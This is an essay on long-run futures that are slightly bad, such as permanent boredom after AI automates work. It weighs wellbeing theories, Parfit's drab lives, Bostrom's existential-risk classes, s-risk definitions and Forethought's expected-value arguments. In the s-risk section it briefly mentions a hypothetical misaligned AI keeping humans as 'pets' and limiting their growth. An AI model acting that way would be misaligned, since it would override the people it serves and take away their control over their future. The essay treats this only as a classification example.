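# Persistent mild disvalue and the ranking of long-run AI futures

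## What counts as persistent mild disvalue

Persistent mild disvalue is a condition that is slightly bad for the people who live with it and lasts through much or all of a future. For example, advanced AI might take over most work in a future where everyone is safe and has enough to eat, people live for centuries, and there are no wars or plagues. But for millions of years, most people are slightly bored most of the time. People who compare long-run AI futures have mostly worried about human extinction and suffering on a vast scale. The future in this example involves neither, and it is not obvious how bad it is, or whether it is bad at all.

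### Wellbeing and the size of a harm

Whether boredom is bad for someone depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers use "wellbeing" for how well a life goes for the person living it, rather than how admirable or useful it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts accounts of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them.

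For a hedonist, mild boredom is bad only because it feels slightly unpleasant. For a desire theorist, it is bad if bored people want to be doing something else. An objective-list theorist will probably point to goods that boredom keeps out of a life, such as achievement, but a missing good is not obviously a bad. Philosophers have written far more about goods than about bads, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and have only recently begun to correct the imbalance.

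Wellbeing is negative when it falls below the zero point, the level at which a life or an experience is neither good nor bad for the one who has it. Philosophers disagree about where this point lies, but the idea of disvalue requires one, because "slightly bad" must mean slightly below zero rather than slightly worse than one had hoped. The zero point applies separately to moments and to whole lives, so a dull afternoon can be below zero in a life that is far above it overall.

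The standard way of measuring a harm goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed seven circumstances that bear on the value of a pleasure or pain. Three of them fix the size of a harm once it has happened: its intensity, its duration and its extent, which is the number of people it affects. (The others are its certainty, its nearness in time, and the chances that more of the same or its opposite will follow.) Bentham's procedure was to add up one person's pleasures and pains, take the balance, repeat this for everyone concerned, and sum the results. If a harm stays constant and affects everyone alike, the sum reduces to a multiplication:

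size of harm = intensity × duration × number affected

Suppose mild boredom has an intensity of 1 per person per year, and a horrific catastrophe has an intensity of 1,000. If the catastrophe affects 10 billion people for ten years, the total is 10^14 units. Mild boredom in the same population over a million years totals 10^16 units, a hundred times as much. These numbers are invented, and 1,000 may be much too low. But if harms can be multiplied in this way, which many philosophers deny, long durations and large populations can make up for low intensity.

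### Four futures that are easy to confuse

Calling a future bland or disappointing doesn't specify what is wrong with it. The table distinguishes four possibilities by listing the goods and bads in a typical life separately. The scores are again invented, on a scale where the best feasible life gets 10 and the zero point is 0.

| Future | Goods | Bads | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but could have been better | 6 | 0 | 6 |
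| Drab but painless | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Good lives with a chronic mild bad | 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Mildly bad lives | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The distance between 6 and 10 is a shortfall, the gap between how good a future is and how good it could have been. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall radically short of what is possible. He leans towards expecting less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible futures, even if humanity survives. Nobody in such a future has to be badly off. MacAskill says his concern is generally with making good futures better, not with avoiding futures that are bad on balance.

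Other writers distinguish less carefully between a shortfall and disvalue. The essay *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* introduces its subject as a future in which civilization lasts for millennia, "nothing particularly bad happens", and humanity never comes close to its potential, which is a shortfall. But its leading example is a world where about 10 billion people have escaped poverty while wild animals continue to suffer, so much that sentient life as a whole contains more suffering than happiness. This future is a shortfall for the people in it, but more than mild disvalue for the animals.

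Only the last two rows of the table contain anything bad. A chronic mild bad is a small, lasting bad inside a life that may still be good overall. For example, someone might have friends, health and projects but be bored for part of every day. This person would be better off without the boredom, but still has good reason to be glad to be alive. A mildly bad life is one whose total wellbeing is slightly below zero. The difference matters a great deal over long periods if the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, as the total view holds. Another million years of mildly bad lives would then be a large loss, while the same period of good lives with some boredom in them would be a large gain.

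A future in which people are slightly bored most of the time could be good or bad for them overall. That description covers how they usually feel, but leaves out what else their lives contain and whether it outweighs the boredom.

For the many people who weigh bads more heavily than goods, it matters whether a life loses half a unit through a missing good or through the presence of a bad. On a plain sum, the two losses are equal. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, describes the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life has more suffering than happiness, and at best neutral to create someone whose life has more good than bad. MacAskill takes a milder position. Allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, he would give bads such as suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At a weight of ten, the half-unit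 of boredom in the table counts as five, and the balance of those otherwise good lives drops from 5.5 to 1. A missing good of the same size would get no such multiplier, so mistaking one for the other can lead to an error by a large factor.

### Muzak and potatoes

The drab but painless future is the hardest of the four to classify, because it sounds bad. Its best-known version comes from *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, in which Parfit (1986) imagined an enormous population, Z, whose members all have lives barely worth living. Parfit was challenging the total view, which implies that Z, if it is large enough, is better than a world of ten billion people with a very high quality of life. He called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

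Parfit pointed out that a life can be barely worth living because its ecstasies only just make up for its agonies, or because it is painless but drab. He chose the drab kind for Z. The people there have only "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is bland recorded background music), but they never suffer, and he stipulated that there is "nothing bad in each of these lives".

If we accept that stipulation, Z contains no disvalue, mild or otherwise. Parfit says Z repels us because its people have lives barely worth living and most of the good things in life have gone. Both reasons concern missing goods. He adds that Z would be less repugnant if each person could have, just once, one of the best experiences or activities in life, with muzak and potatoes the rest of the time. This change would add something good without removing anything bad, which suggests that the problem with Z is not something bad in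 people's lives.

Parfit also made the comparison within a single life. He imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity, an endless life of muzak and potatoes that is always barely worth living. If each drab day adds the same small value, the total grows without limit and eventually exceeds the value of the century. Parfit still preferred the century, and held that no amount of the drab kind of value could be as good for him. A similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia compares eighty years of fulfilling human life with the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels very faint pleasure for as long as one likes. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted. They can prefer it without thinking that the oyster is badly off, and Parfit granted that every day of the Drab Eternity would be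 worth living. The Drab Eternity is a shortfall, possibly a huge one, because it is much worse than the alternative.

There is a natural objection: a real person with only muzak and potatoes would be bored and lonely within a week. This is surely true of most people, but then the life contains something bad, and it is no longer the life that Parfit described. A contented listener to muzak has a drab life. A listener who is restless and longs for something else has a chronic mild bad, and probably a mildly bad life too, since there is so little good to set against the restlessness. With goods of only 0.1, as in the table, boredom worth 0.2 is enough to take the life below zero. So a drab future may sit very close to a mildly bad one, and what separates them is whether the people in it mind. (An objective-list theorist may want to add bads that nobody feels, such as being deceived, but would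 have to argue for each of them.)

### The arithmetic of a comfortable, meaningless future

The same confusion between shortfall and disvalue affects an attempt to put numbers on a future of this kind. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. Its author calls boredom "suffering's quieter twin" and warns that a future without pain might be a mass production of meaninglessness. The model behind the warning gives each life a value U, a weighted sum of a score for pleasure, H, and a score for meaning, M:

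U = w_H × H + w_M × M

The author weights pleasure at 0.4 and meaning at 0.6. Life in a world like the present one scores 0.70 for pleasure and 0.50 for meaning, so its value is 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. In the imagined future, which the author calls hedonic stasis, pain has almost vanished and so has meaning. Pleasure rises to 0.95, meaning falls to 0.05, and the value of a life is 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41. Each life is worth 0.17 less, a drop of about 29%. Across 10^15 future lives, the loss comes to 1.7 × 10^14 units, which the author describes as a welfare deficit on a cosmic scale.

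But 0.41 is positive, so a quadrillion lives at that score add up to 4.1 × 10^14 units of value, while extinction would score zero because it leaves no lives. In the model, the comfortable and meaningless future is therefore much better than no future, and the author has calculated a shortfall in value rather than disvalue. No life in the model can fall below zero, because both scores run from 0 to 1 and both weights are positive.

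The author says that the imagined future delivers about 70.7% of the present's moral value, which makes sense only if a score of 0 means no value. This rules out, perhaps unintentionally, a reading that might support the stronger claim, in which a neutral life scores 0.5. On that reading, the present would be slightly good, at 0.08 above neutral, and the future would be slightly bad, at 0.09 below it, which would fit persistent mild disvalue.

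The model also doesn't include boredom. People with a pleasure score of 0.95 and almost no pain are presumably not bored most of the time, since boredom is unpleasant. They are closer to Parfit's contented listeners, though their pleasures are better. To represent the future of slight boredom, the model would need another term that subtracts value for it. Subtracting 0.05 would leave each life at 0.36, a good life with a chronic mild bad. The lives would become mildly bad only if the subtraction exceeded 0.41.

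Even the shortfall depends on the weights, which the author chose without arguing for them. The results below use the essay's scores with different weights.

| Weight on pleasure | Weight on meaning | Present | Hedonic stasis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.23 | −57% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | −29% |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.63 | about 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.77 | +17% |
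| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +36% |

The author tries the weights in the top row, to show that the loss could be larger, but none of those below the second row. If pleasure has more than about 0.64 of the weight, the painless future scores higher than the present. The last row gives the hedonist's weighting, which is also Bentham's. The essay quotes Bentham near its start to support the idea that boredom is a grave danger, but on his theory the future with these scores is more than a third better than the present.

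A smaller error is that ten billion people over 100,000 years make 10^15 years of life, not 10^15 lives. If people live for a hundred years each, there are 10^13 lives, and the total loss is a hundred times smaller. Bostrom (2012) does this kind of conversion correctly in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimating that a billion people on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10^16 lives of normal length. The error doesn't affect the 29% figure, and 10^13 is still a great many lives.

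### Two claims to test

So the essay does not establish that a bland future would be bad for the people in it. Anyone who thinks that persistent mild disvalue deserves more attention has to defend two claims. The first is that it is plausible that people who lack very little would still suffer boredom or some other mild bad, and that this would last for a very long time without fading or prompting anyone to fix it. In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy give one reason to take this seriously. They expect AI to take over many of the activities that now give people a sense of purpose, and they think this danger is largely neglected. This leaves open whether people without those activities would be badly off or only less well off than they might have been.

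The other claim is that current ways of ranking futures give such futures too little weight. The rankings rely on two categories, existential risks and s-risks. Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. An s-risk is a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, and some definitions, such as the one in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, also require the suffering to be intense. Slight boredom involves neither extinction nor intense suffering. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) holds that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were dichotomous in value, with almost nothing in the middle. A future with millions of years of safe, comfortable, slightly bored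 people seems at first sight to fall in the middle.

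## Where existing classifications of bad futures place it

The best-known classification of risks, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), places a mild harm that lasts through a whole future next to existential risk but outside it. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (the size of the population at risk) and severity (how badly the risk would affect those people).

Bostrom classifies harms by scope and severity. Scope can be personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) or pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). A harm is imperceptible if people would barely notice it, endurable if it is significant but does not completely ruin their quality of life, and crushing if it kills them or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life. Of the fifteen combinations of scope and severity, existential risks are those that are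 pan-generational and crushing.

If everyone in a million-year future is slightly bored, the harm is pan-generational but endurable, so it goes in the neighbouring cell. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), used a grid with three levels of scope, the widest being global, and two of severity, endurable and terminal. That grid would have classed both a dull decade for all of humanity and a dull million years as global and endurable, while the later grid separates them.

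Slight boredom may not be bad enough to count as endurable, since Bostrom defines endurable harms as significant ones. But slightly bored people notice their boredom, so the harm is not quite imperceptible either. Torres objected to this part of the scheme in *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, arguing that imperceptible harms are endurable harms that people barely notice, rather than a separate category. On that view, slight boredom is endurable however slight it is. The choice between the two categories makes little difference here, because neither counts as existential.

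Bostrom says that, for a given probability, risks become more serious as their scope and severity increase. Permanent boredom is therefore less serious than extinction and more serious than a boring century. But the grid provides no way to compare it with a harm that is more severe and affects fewer people, such as a famine that kills a hundred million. That comparison requires weighing severity against scope, as Bentham did by multiplying them, and the grid's levels have no numerical values.

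People who have extended the grid have mostly extended it towards greater severity. Bostrom mentions that one could add a "hellish" level, for states much worse than death, but doesn't develop the idea. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018) begins with the question of what a hellish risk to many generations would look like. Liu's video script *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction* (2024) does include an example of a wide but slight harm, in which a famous painting burns and millions or billions of people never get to see it. Liu uses it to explain the two axes and soon moves on to extinction and astronomical suffering.

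### Bostrom's four classes of existential risk

The grid suggests that a dull future is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition makes this less certain, because it also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential, which a civilization might suffer without anyone in it feeling crushed. He distinguishes four classes of existential catastrophe: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. All four depend on the idea of technological maturity, in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. A civilization could reach this state and its people could still be slightly bored from then on.

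This future does not count as human extinction in Bostrom's classification. He defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the bored people could be AIs or heavily modified descendants of ours. They could also die out after a billion dull years, since he counts only extinction that comes before technological maturity.

Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation covers futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off. A mature civilization can't be in this class, even if its culture hasn't changed for a million years. Bostrom says in a note that a civilization counts as mature if it could easily develop and deploy the technology if it decided to, so people who could settle the galaxy but choose not to still qualify. A humanity that never got past preindustrial technology would be permanently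 stagnant, however absorbing its members found their lives.

So "stagnation risk" would be a misleading name for the risk of permanent boredom, unless one adds that the stagnation is in culture and individual lives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, uses a wider notion and counts a threat as existential if it would permanently keep civilization from the "technological, moral, or cultural heights" it might otherwise reach. Permanent cultural stagnation could qualify under that definition, but the reason would be the heights civilization failed to reach, not people's boredom.

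Flawed realization is the most likely of Bostrom's classes to fit a future of persistent mild disvalue. In this class, humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". A flaw is irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it later, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized. In one version, unconsummated realization, humanity has the technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's examples include a rich world of machines without consciousness, and a vast number of minds that are "far less happy than they could have been".

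These are examples of missing value, and a flawed realization doesn't require anyone to be badly off. Whether the bored civilization qualifies depends on how good its people's lives are otherwise. In the earlier table of four futures, the best feasible life scores 10. If the population is as large as it could be, drab but painless lives, at 0.1, realize 1% of the feasible value, which is surely dismal. Mildly bad lives, at −0.5, are worse still. But good lives with a chronic mild bad, at 5.5, realize 55%, which would be hard to call a small part. If the population were only a thousandth of what it could have been, that figure would fall to 0.055% on the total view, but boredom would explain very little of the shortfall.

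A chronic mild bad such as boredom can't make a future of otherwise good lives dismal just by lasting. Bostrom points out that persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss over an astronomically long future, which is why he thinks a flawed realization can be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. He is right about the absolute size of the loss, but the test for a dismal flaw is the fraction of feasible value lost. Boredom that takes half a unit out of a possible 10 removes 5% of the feasible value whether it lasts one year or a billion, because the feasible total grows as fast as the loss does.

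The flaw must also be irremediable. On Bostrom's account, a technologically mature civilization could modify human biology, so it could presumably relieve mild boredom if it wanted to. The future would be a flawed realization only if something stopped people from making the change.

Boredom might also set in late. Bostrom describes another version of flawed realization, called ephemeral realization, in which an excellent start is bound to degenerate, giving "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". If very long lives inevitably become tedious, a civilization of people who live for a million years might fit this description. If tedium is avoidable and people drift into it later, the case would be closer to subsequent ruination, where humanity's prospects at maturity are good but some later development permanently ruins them. Bostrom's examples of how such declines could happen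 are wars, destructive competition and hostile extraterrestrials. A mild loss is hardly ruin, so both labels suit a slide into mildly bad or nearly worthless lives better than a slide from 6 to 5.5.

A boring future could also count as an existential risk if we are unsure how bad it would be. Bostrom accepts that identifying a flawed realization takes a value judgment, and that people may be unsure of their values. He would therefore count a situation as an existential risk if we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants, and says that we would still risk choosing one that looks ideal at the time but is dismally flawed. A comfortable future that turned out to be dull is a natural example. Someone who thinks that such a future might be nearly worthless can treat it as an existential risk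 in this sense, but someone who is confident that the lives in it would be good, only somewhat boring, can't.

### S-risks and the word "intense"

Definitions of s-risk differ on whether a huge amount of mild suffering counts as one. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), define s-risks by the amount of suffering, which has to be "cosmically significant", and set no minimum intensity. One of their examples is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They do not say how unhappy these beings are. If mild boredom is a form of suffering at all, enough of it could qualify as an s-risk under their definition.

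Althaus and Gloor use "significant" to mean significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only the suffering that our actions could affect. DiGiovanni describes the expected amount as the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probability. A small chance of something horrific can therefore make this threshold very high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one in a thousand chance of a future with 10^40 units of suffering. That chance alone adds 10^37 units to the expected amount. A dull future with 10^34 units of mild boredom would be at most a thousandth of expected suffering, and might not be significant, even if it far exceeded all the suffering on Earth so far.

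An older version of the wiki page on s-risks at LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, defined them by the amount of suffering, which had to vastly exceed all the suffering that had existed on Earth but did not have to be intense. The page classed filling the universe with copies of "mildly unhappy experiences" as an s-risk, although very likely not a fate worse than death.

On the current LessWrong page, ignoranceprior and colleagues count an outcome as an s-risk only if it involves intense suffering, so a universe of mild unhappiness no longer qualifies. They replaced the mild example with a universe tiled with experiences of severe suffering, which they think would probably be worse than death. They made the change after the Foundational Research Institute, an organization that works on s-risks, became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and no later than 25 April 2021, when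 the page was last edited.

Other descriptions also focus on severe suffering. DiGiovanni quotes Althaus and Gloor's definition but then describes s-risks as cases where large numbers of future beings undergo "intense involuntary suffering". This focus is partly practical. DiGiovanni thinks preventing the worst outcomes is more promising than moving typical futures towards having no suffering, because some futures could be far worse than typical. Liu describes an s-risk as one that makes lives "worse than non-existence". Taken literally, this would include a life slightly below zero, but the script's examples are galaxies of tyrants in constant war and cruel factory farms on innumerable planets.

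The wiki editors also divide existential risks into four kinds, according to whether they involve extinction and whether they involve immense suffering. Their example of a risk that involves neither is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from ours, that keeps humans as "pets" and limits their growth. The universe of mild unhappiness would presumably now fall into the same category. But that category covers every existential risk without extinction or immense suffering. The editors do not say what the pets' lives are like, and humans who were kept well could have any of the four kinds of life in the earlier table.

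### Names for what is left over

Michael Dickens, in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A disappointing future falls short of that potential without extinction, collapse or dystopia. Dickens's examples are futures in which wild animals continue to suffer, humanity never leaves the solar system, or humanity never fills the universe with "maximally flourishing beings". In the last case, people might live happily all over the galaxy but spend most of their energy on things like heating and transport. Dickens would still find this disappointing because they could use that energy to create more and happier minds.

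He admits that it is debatable whether a disappointing future is a kind of existential catastrophe. A civilization that "putters around on earth" until the sun expands might technically be one. He keeps the terms apart because people who try to reduce existential risk almost always work on near-term extinction or global disasters, and avoiding a disappointing future may take different work. This reason is sensible, but it doesn't help much in classifying a future of boredom. A future is disappointing if it falls far short of the best one, so the people in it could be blissful, contented, bored or slightly unhappy on balance.

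In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI and of human enhancements*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy introduced the term "i-risk" for undesirable scenarios in which humans, and potentially other minds, can no longer pursue their ikigai (Japanese for a reason or purpose to live). Their paper on virtual worlds presents i-risks as a distinct level of risk beside existential risks and s-risks. It describes existential risks as scenarios in which humans become extinct, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition and makes i-risks look more separate from existential risks than they are. For someone who thinks that purpose is most of what makes a life good, a future in which AI had permanently taken it away could already be a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense.

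Ziesche explained the motive for the term on the Ikigai Tribe podcast, in the episode *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*: "Even if we survive and we don't suffer, then there's still something missing." That describes a shortfall, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy also distinguish ikigai taishō, the activities that give people purpose, from ikigai kan, the resulting feeling of satisfaction and of a life worth living. Someone who loses the activities but keeps the feeling may have a good life that could have been better, while someone who loses both is worse off, perhaps by a lot. Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest three possible indicators of the problem, none of them a mild harm: the suicide rate, drug addiction and the number of hikikomori, people who withdraw from society.

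The 2025 interview *Soenke Ziesche - IkigAI & AI, Ikigai Risk* still uses the term, for the danger that AI will automate what gives people purpose as well as what earns them a living. Grey and Segerie cover i-risks only in an optional note, about people who are safe and comfortable but "existentially adrift". They also put s-risks in an optional note, so this isn't necessarily a judgment on how much i-risks matter. A mild permanent harm would be hard to place on the survey's main scale, which runs from individual and local harms, through catastrophic ones that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow for recovery, to existential ones. Permanent boredom for everyone, for example, would be too widespread to count as local and too lasting to count as catastrophic, but it may not be existential.

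The table below matches these categories with the four futures, assuming that each condition is permanent, affects nearly everyone and can't be corrected later, that the population is as large as it could be, and that mild boredom is a kind of suffering.

| Future | Flawed realization | S-risk (Althaus and Gloor) | S-risk (present LessWrong wiki) | Disappointing future | I-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
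| Good, but could have been better | Probably not | No | No | Arguably | If purpose is what is missing |
| Drab but painless | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Good lives with a chronic mild bad | Probably not | If there is enough of it | No | Arguably | If it comes from a lack of purpose |
| Mildly bad lives | Yes | If there is enough of it | No | Yes, unless they make a dystopia | If they come from a lack of purpose |

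Only Althaus and Gloor's definition separates the bottom two futures, which contain something bad, from the top two, which don't. The change of definition on LessWrong is therefore substantive, because mild suffering no longer counts as an s-risk however much of it there is, whereas a large enough amount used to count.

### Whether it needs a name

Laura Leighton ran into a similar gap and asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for a term that relates to "s-risk" as "catastrophic risk" relates to "existential risk". Leighton wanted to write about a risk of suffering that deserved attention but might not be astronomical. Someone who had done research on reducing s-risks replied that there was no standard term. This researcher generally used "s-risk" for suffering on an astronomical scale that makes the value of the whole future negative, and suggested "catastrophic suffering risk" for anything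 less. Under that usage, a future of mildly bad lives could be an s-risk, but a future of good lives with some boredom could not. Althaus and Gloor's future with 10^25 unhappy beings would also not be an s-risk if its 10^35 happy beings outweigh them.

The researcher also advised Leighton not to worry too much about the terms. Existential risks need a boundary because there is a sharp difference between disasters humanity can recover from and those it can't. S-risks have no such sharp difference, so a risk just under the threshold should get the same treatment as one just over it. Leighton was grateful for the advice, having probably wasted time deciding whether something was an s-risk instead of writing about it.

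This argument works well for amounts. If 10^20 units of suffering make an s-risk, then 9.9 × 10^19 units should worry us almost as much, whatever we call them. It works less well for intensity. A universe of slight boredom may be far above the LessWrong wiki's bar in amount but far below it in intensity. One could try to get from an s-risk to that universe in small steps, making the suffering a little milder and more widespread each time, and argue that no step makes the outcome much less bad. But people who hold a lexical view, on which no amount of a lesser bad can outweigh a sufficiently serious one, will reject one of the steps and accept a sharp line there.

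Existential risks are treated as a separate category because their harm is permanent, and mild harms can be permanent too. A civilization can recover from a dull century, but by definition it can't recover from boredom that lasts for the rest of its future. This seems a good enough reason to have a term for permanent mild harms, which are easy to overlook without one. Bostrom calls any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe an "OK outcome", so a future of good lives with permanent mild boredom would probably count as OK, as would the same future without the boredom.

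## How expected-value comparisons treat middling futures

Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an OK outcome. The rule therefore gives them no reason to prefer a delightful future to a slightly boring one.

Bostrom needn't think that all OK outcomes are equally good. Maxipok is a shortcut for maximizing expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The shortcut works if the differences between OK outcomes are too small to affect which action is best, or if nobody can influence them. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought describes an assumption that would help justify maxipok, which it calls Dichotomy. On this assumption, likely futures form two clusters, one near worthless and the other very good, and nothing we do can move the future out of them. To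 derive maxipok from Dichotomy, one must also assume that we can change the probability of ending up in the bad cluster, and that differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two.

In the earlier table of four futures, good lives with a chronic mild bad scored 5.5 out of a feasible 10. If such a future is at all likely, Dichotomy is false. Mildly bad lives, at −0.5, are consistent with Dichotomy because they fit into the near-worthless cluster, but placing them there treats them as hardly different from extinction.

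### What maxipok leaves out

Forethought splits the expected gain from an action into a part that maxipok counts and a part that it ignores:

EV gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action and b is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they control. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they do x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they do x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. The first product is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the gain from improving the future if no catastrophe happens.

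Forethought illustrates the difference with a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If we set Kb at 1 and ignore other risks, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

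(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Someone following maxipok would choose the world government, because the rule includes the gain of 0.01 but not the loss of 0.05. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The same calculation applies to boredom. Suppose that the world government left people safe and free but made life slightly duller for everyone, forever, so that the value of the average life fell from 6 to 5.5. This is a loss of about 8.3%, and the net result is about −0.073. In an expected-value comparison, a chronic mild bad can therefore outweigh several percentage points of extinction risk, provided that it lasts, which is a separate question. So expected-value reasoning does not give such a bad too little weight, although maxipok does.

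Forethought proposes replacing the exclusive focus on existential risk with a focus on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of life originating on Earth by at least one part in a thousand. Universal slight boredom would qualify if our decisions could change its probability by a little over one percentage point.

The formula gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero. A permanent future of mildly bad lives probably counts as a flawed realization, and so as an existential catastrophe. If so, an action that replaced extinction with such a future would have no existential impact and no trajectory impact, even though it would make things slightly worse. To count the difference, the formula would need a third term for changes in how bad the catastrophes are.

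### Is the future likely to be near worthless or very good?

Dichotomy seems implausible, because an immortal dictator with a stable global regime could presumably make the world as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything in between. Forethought seriously considers three defences of Dichotomy but rejects them.

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A civilization that achieved 1% of possible value might be bound to reach 90% eventually, in which case widespread boredom would be temporary. Forethought replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep from changing their mind.

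A more careful version of this defence supposes that a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself, with quickly diminishing returns, and y is spending on moral goods, with returns that diminish slowly or not at all. A sufficiently rich person would then spend almost every extra dollar on moral goods, even if they cared only a little about morality. But the wants that never run out may not be moral ones. Some people might want to collect star systems, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Those who do spend on morality might be wrong about it and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

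Another defence is that value might have an upper limit that most futures in which we survive come close to. Forethought models the value of an outcome as f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but levels off below some ceiling. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, live in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few people would give this up for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, and an upper limit on value fits that intuition.

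The ceiling on how good a future can be would have to be low enough for most futures to get near it, and high enough that the present world isn't near it already. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, the value of our actions depends on how many happy aliens there are, which is odd. A floor on badness is much less plausible than a ceiling on goodness, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Without a floor, the values of bad futures can spread over an enormous range, so they don't cluster near zero. There might even be a case for extinction, because with about 10^22 star systems within reach, a chance of more than one in 10^22 that someone fills them all with suffering would make the expected value of survival negative.

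The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources may make all others nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought makes this precise by asking whether the average likely use, excluding harmful and near-best ones, produces less than a thousandth of the value of near-best ones. If so, a galaxy of delighted humans and a galaxy of bored ones might both have close to zero value relative to a near-best use, and boredom would hardly affect the comparison.

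The evidence on this is thin, and Forethought remains agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences are far better than the rest. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. In Forethought's straw polls, people were generally unwilling to take a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

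It also gives two arguments against Dichotomy that don't depend on settling these questions. One is that different groups may divide up space and use it differently. If 40% of resources go to the best possible use and the rest achieve nothing, the future has 40% of its possible value, even though each use is either excellent or worthless. The other is that someone who is unsure between Dichotomy and a smoother spread of futures should expect a mixture of the two, which will usually put some probability on middling futures.

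The argument from division seems to me the stronger one, because it requires only that people go on disagreeing. But it supports a different kind of middling future from the one at issue here. A future that is 40% paradise and 60% desert has a middling total value even if nobody in it is bored. Rejecting Dichotomy shows that middling totals are possible, but it doesn't show that many people will live middling lives.

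### How much a small flaw can cost

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) rates futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Extinction means that humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, and the best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the two, and the paper calls anything above 0.5 "mostly great". A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

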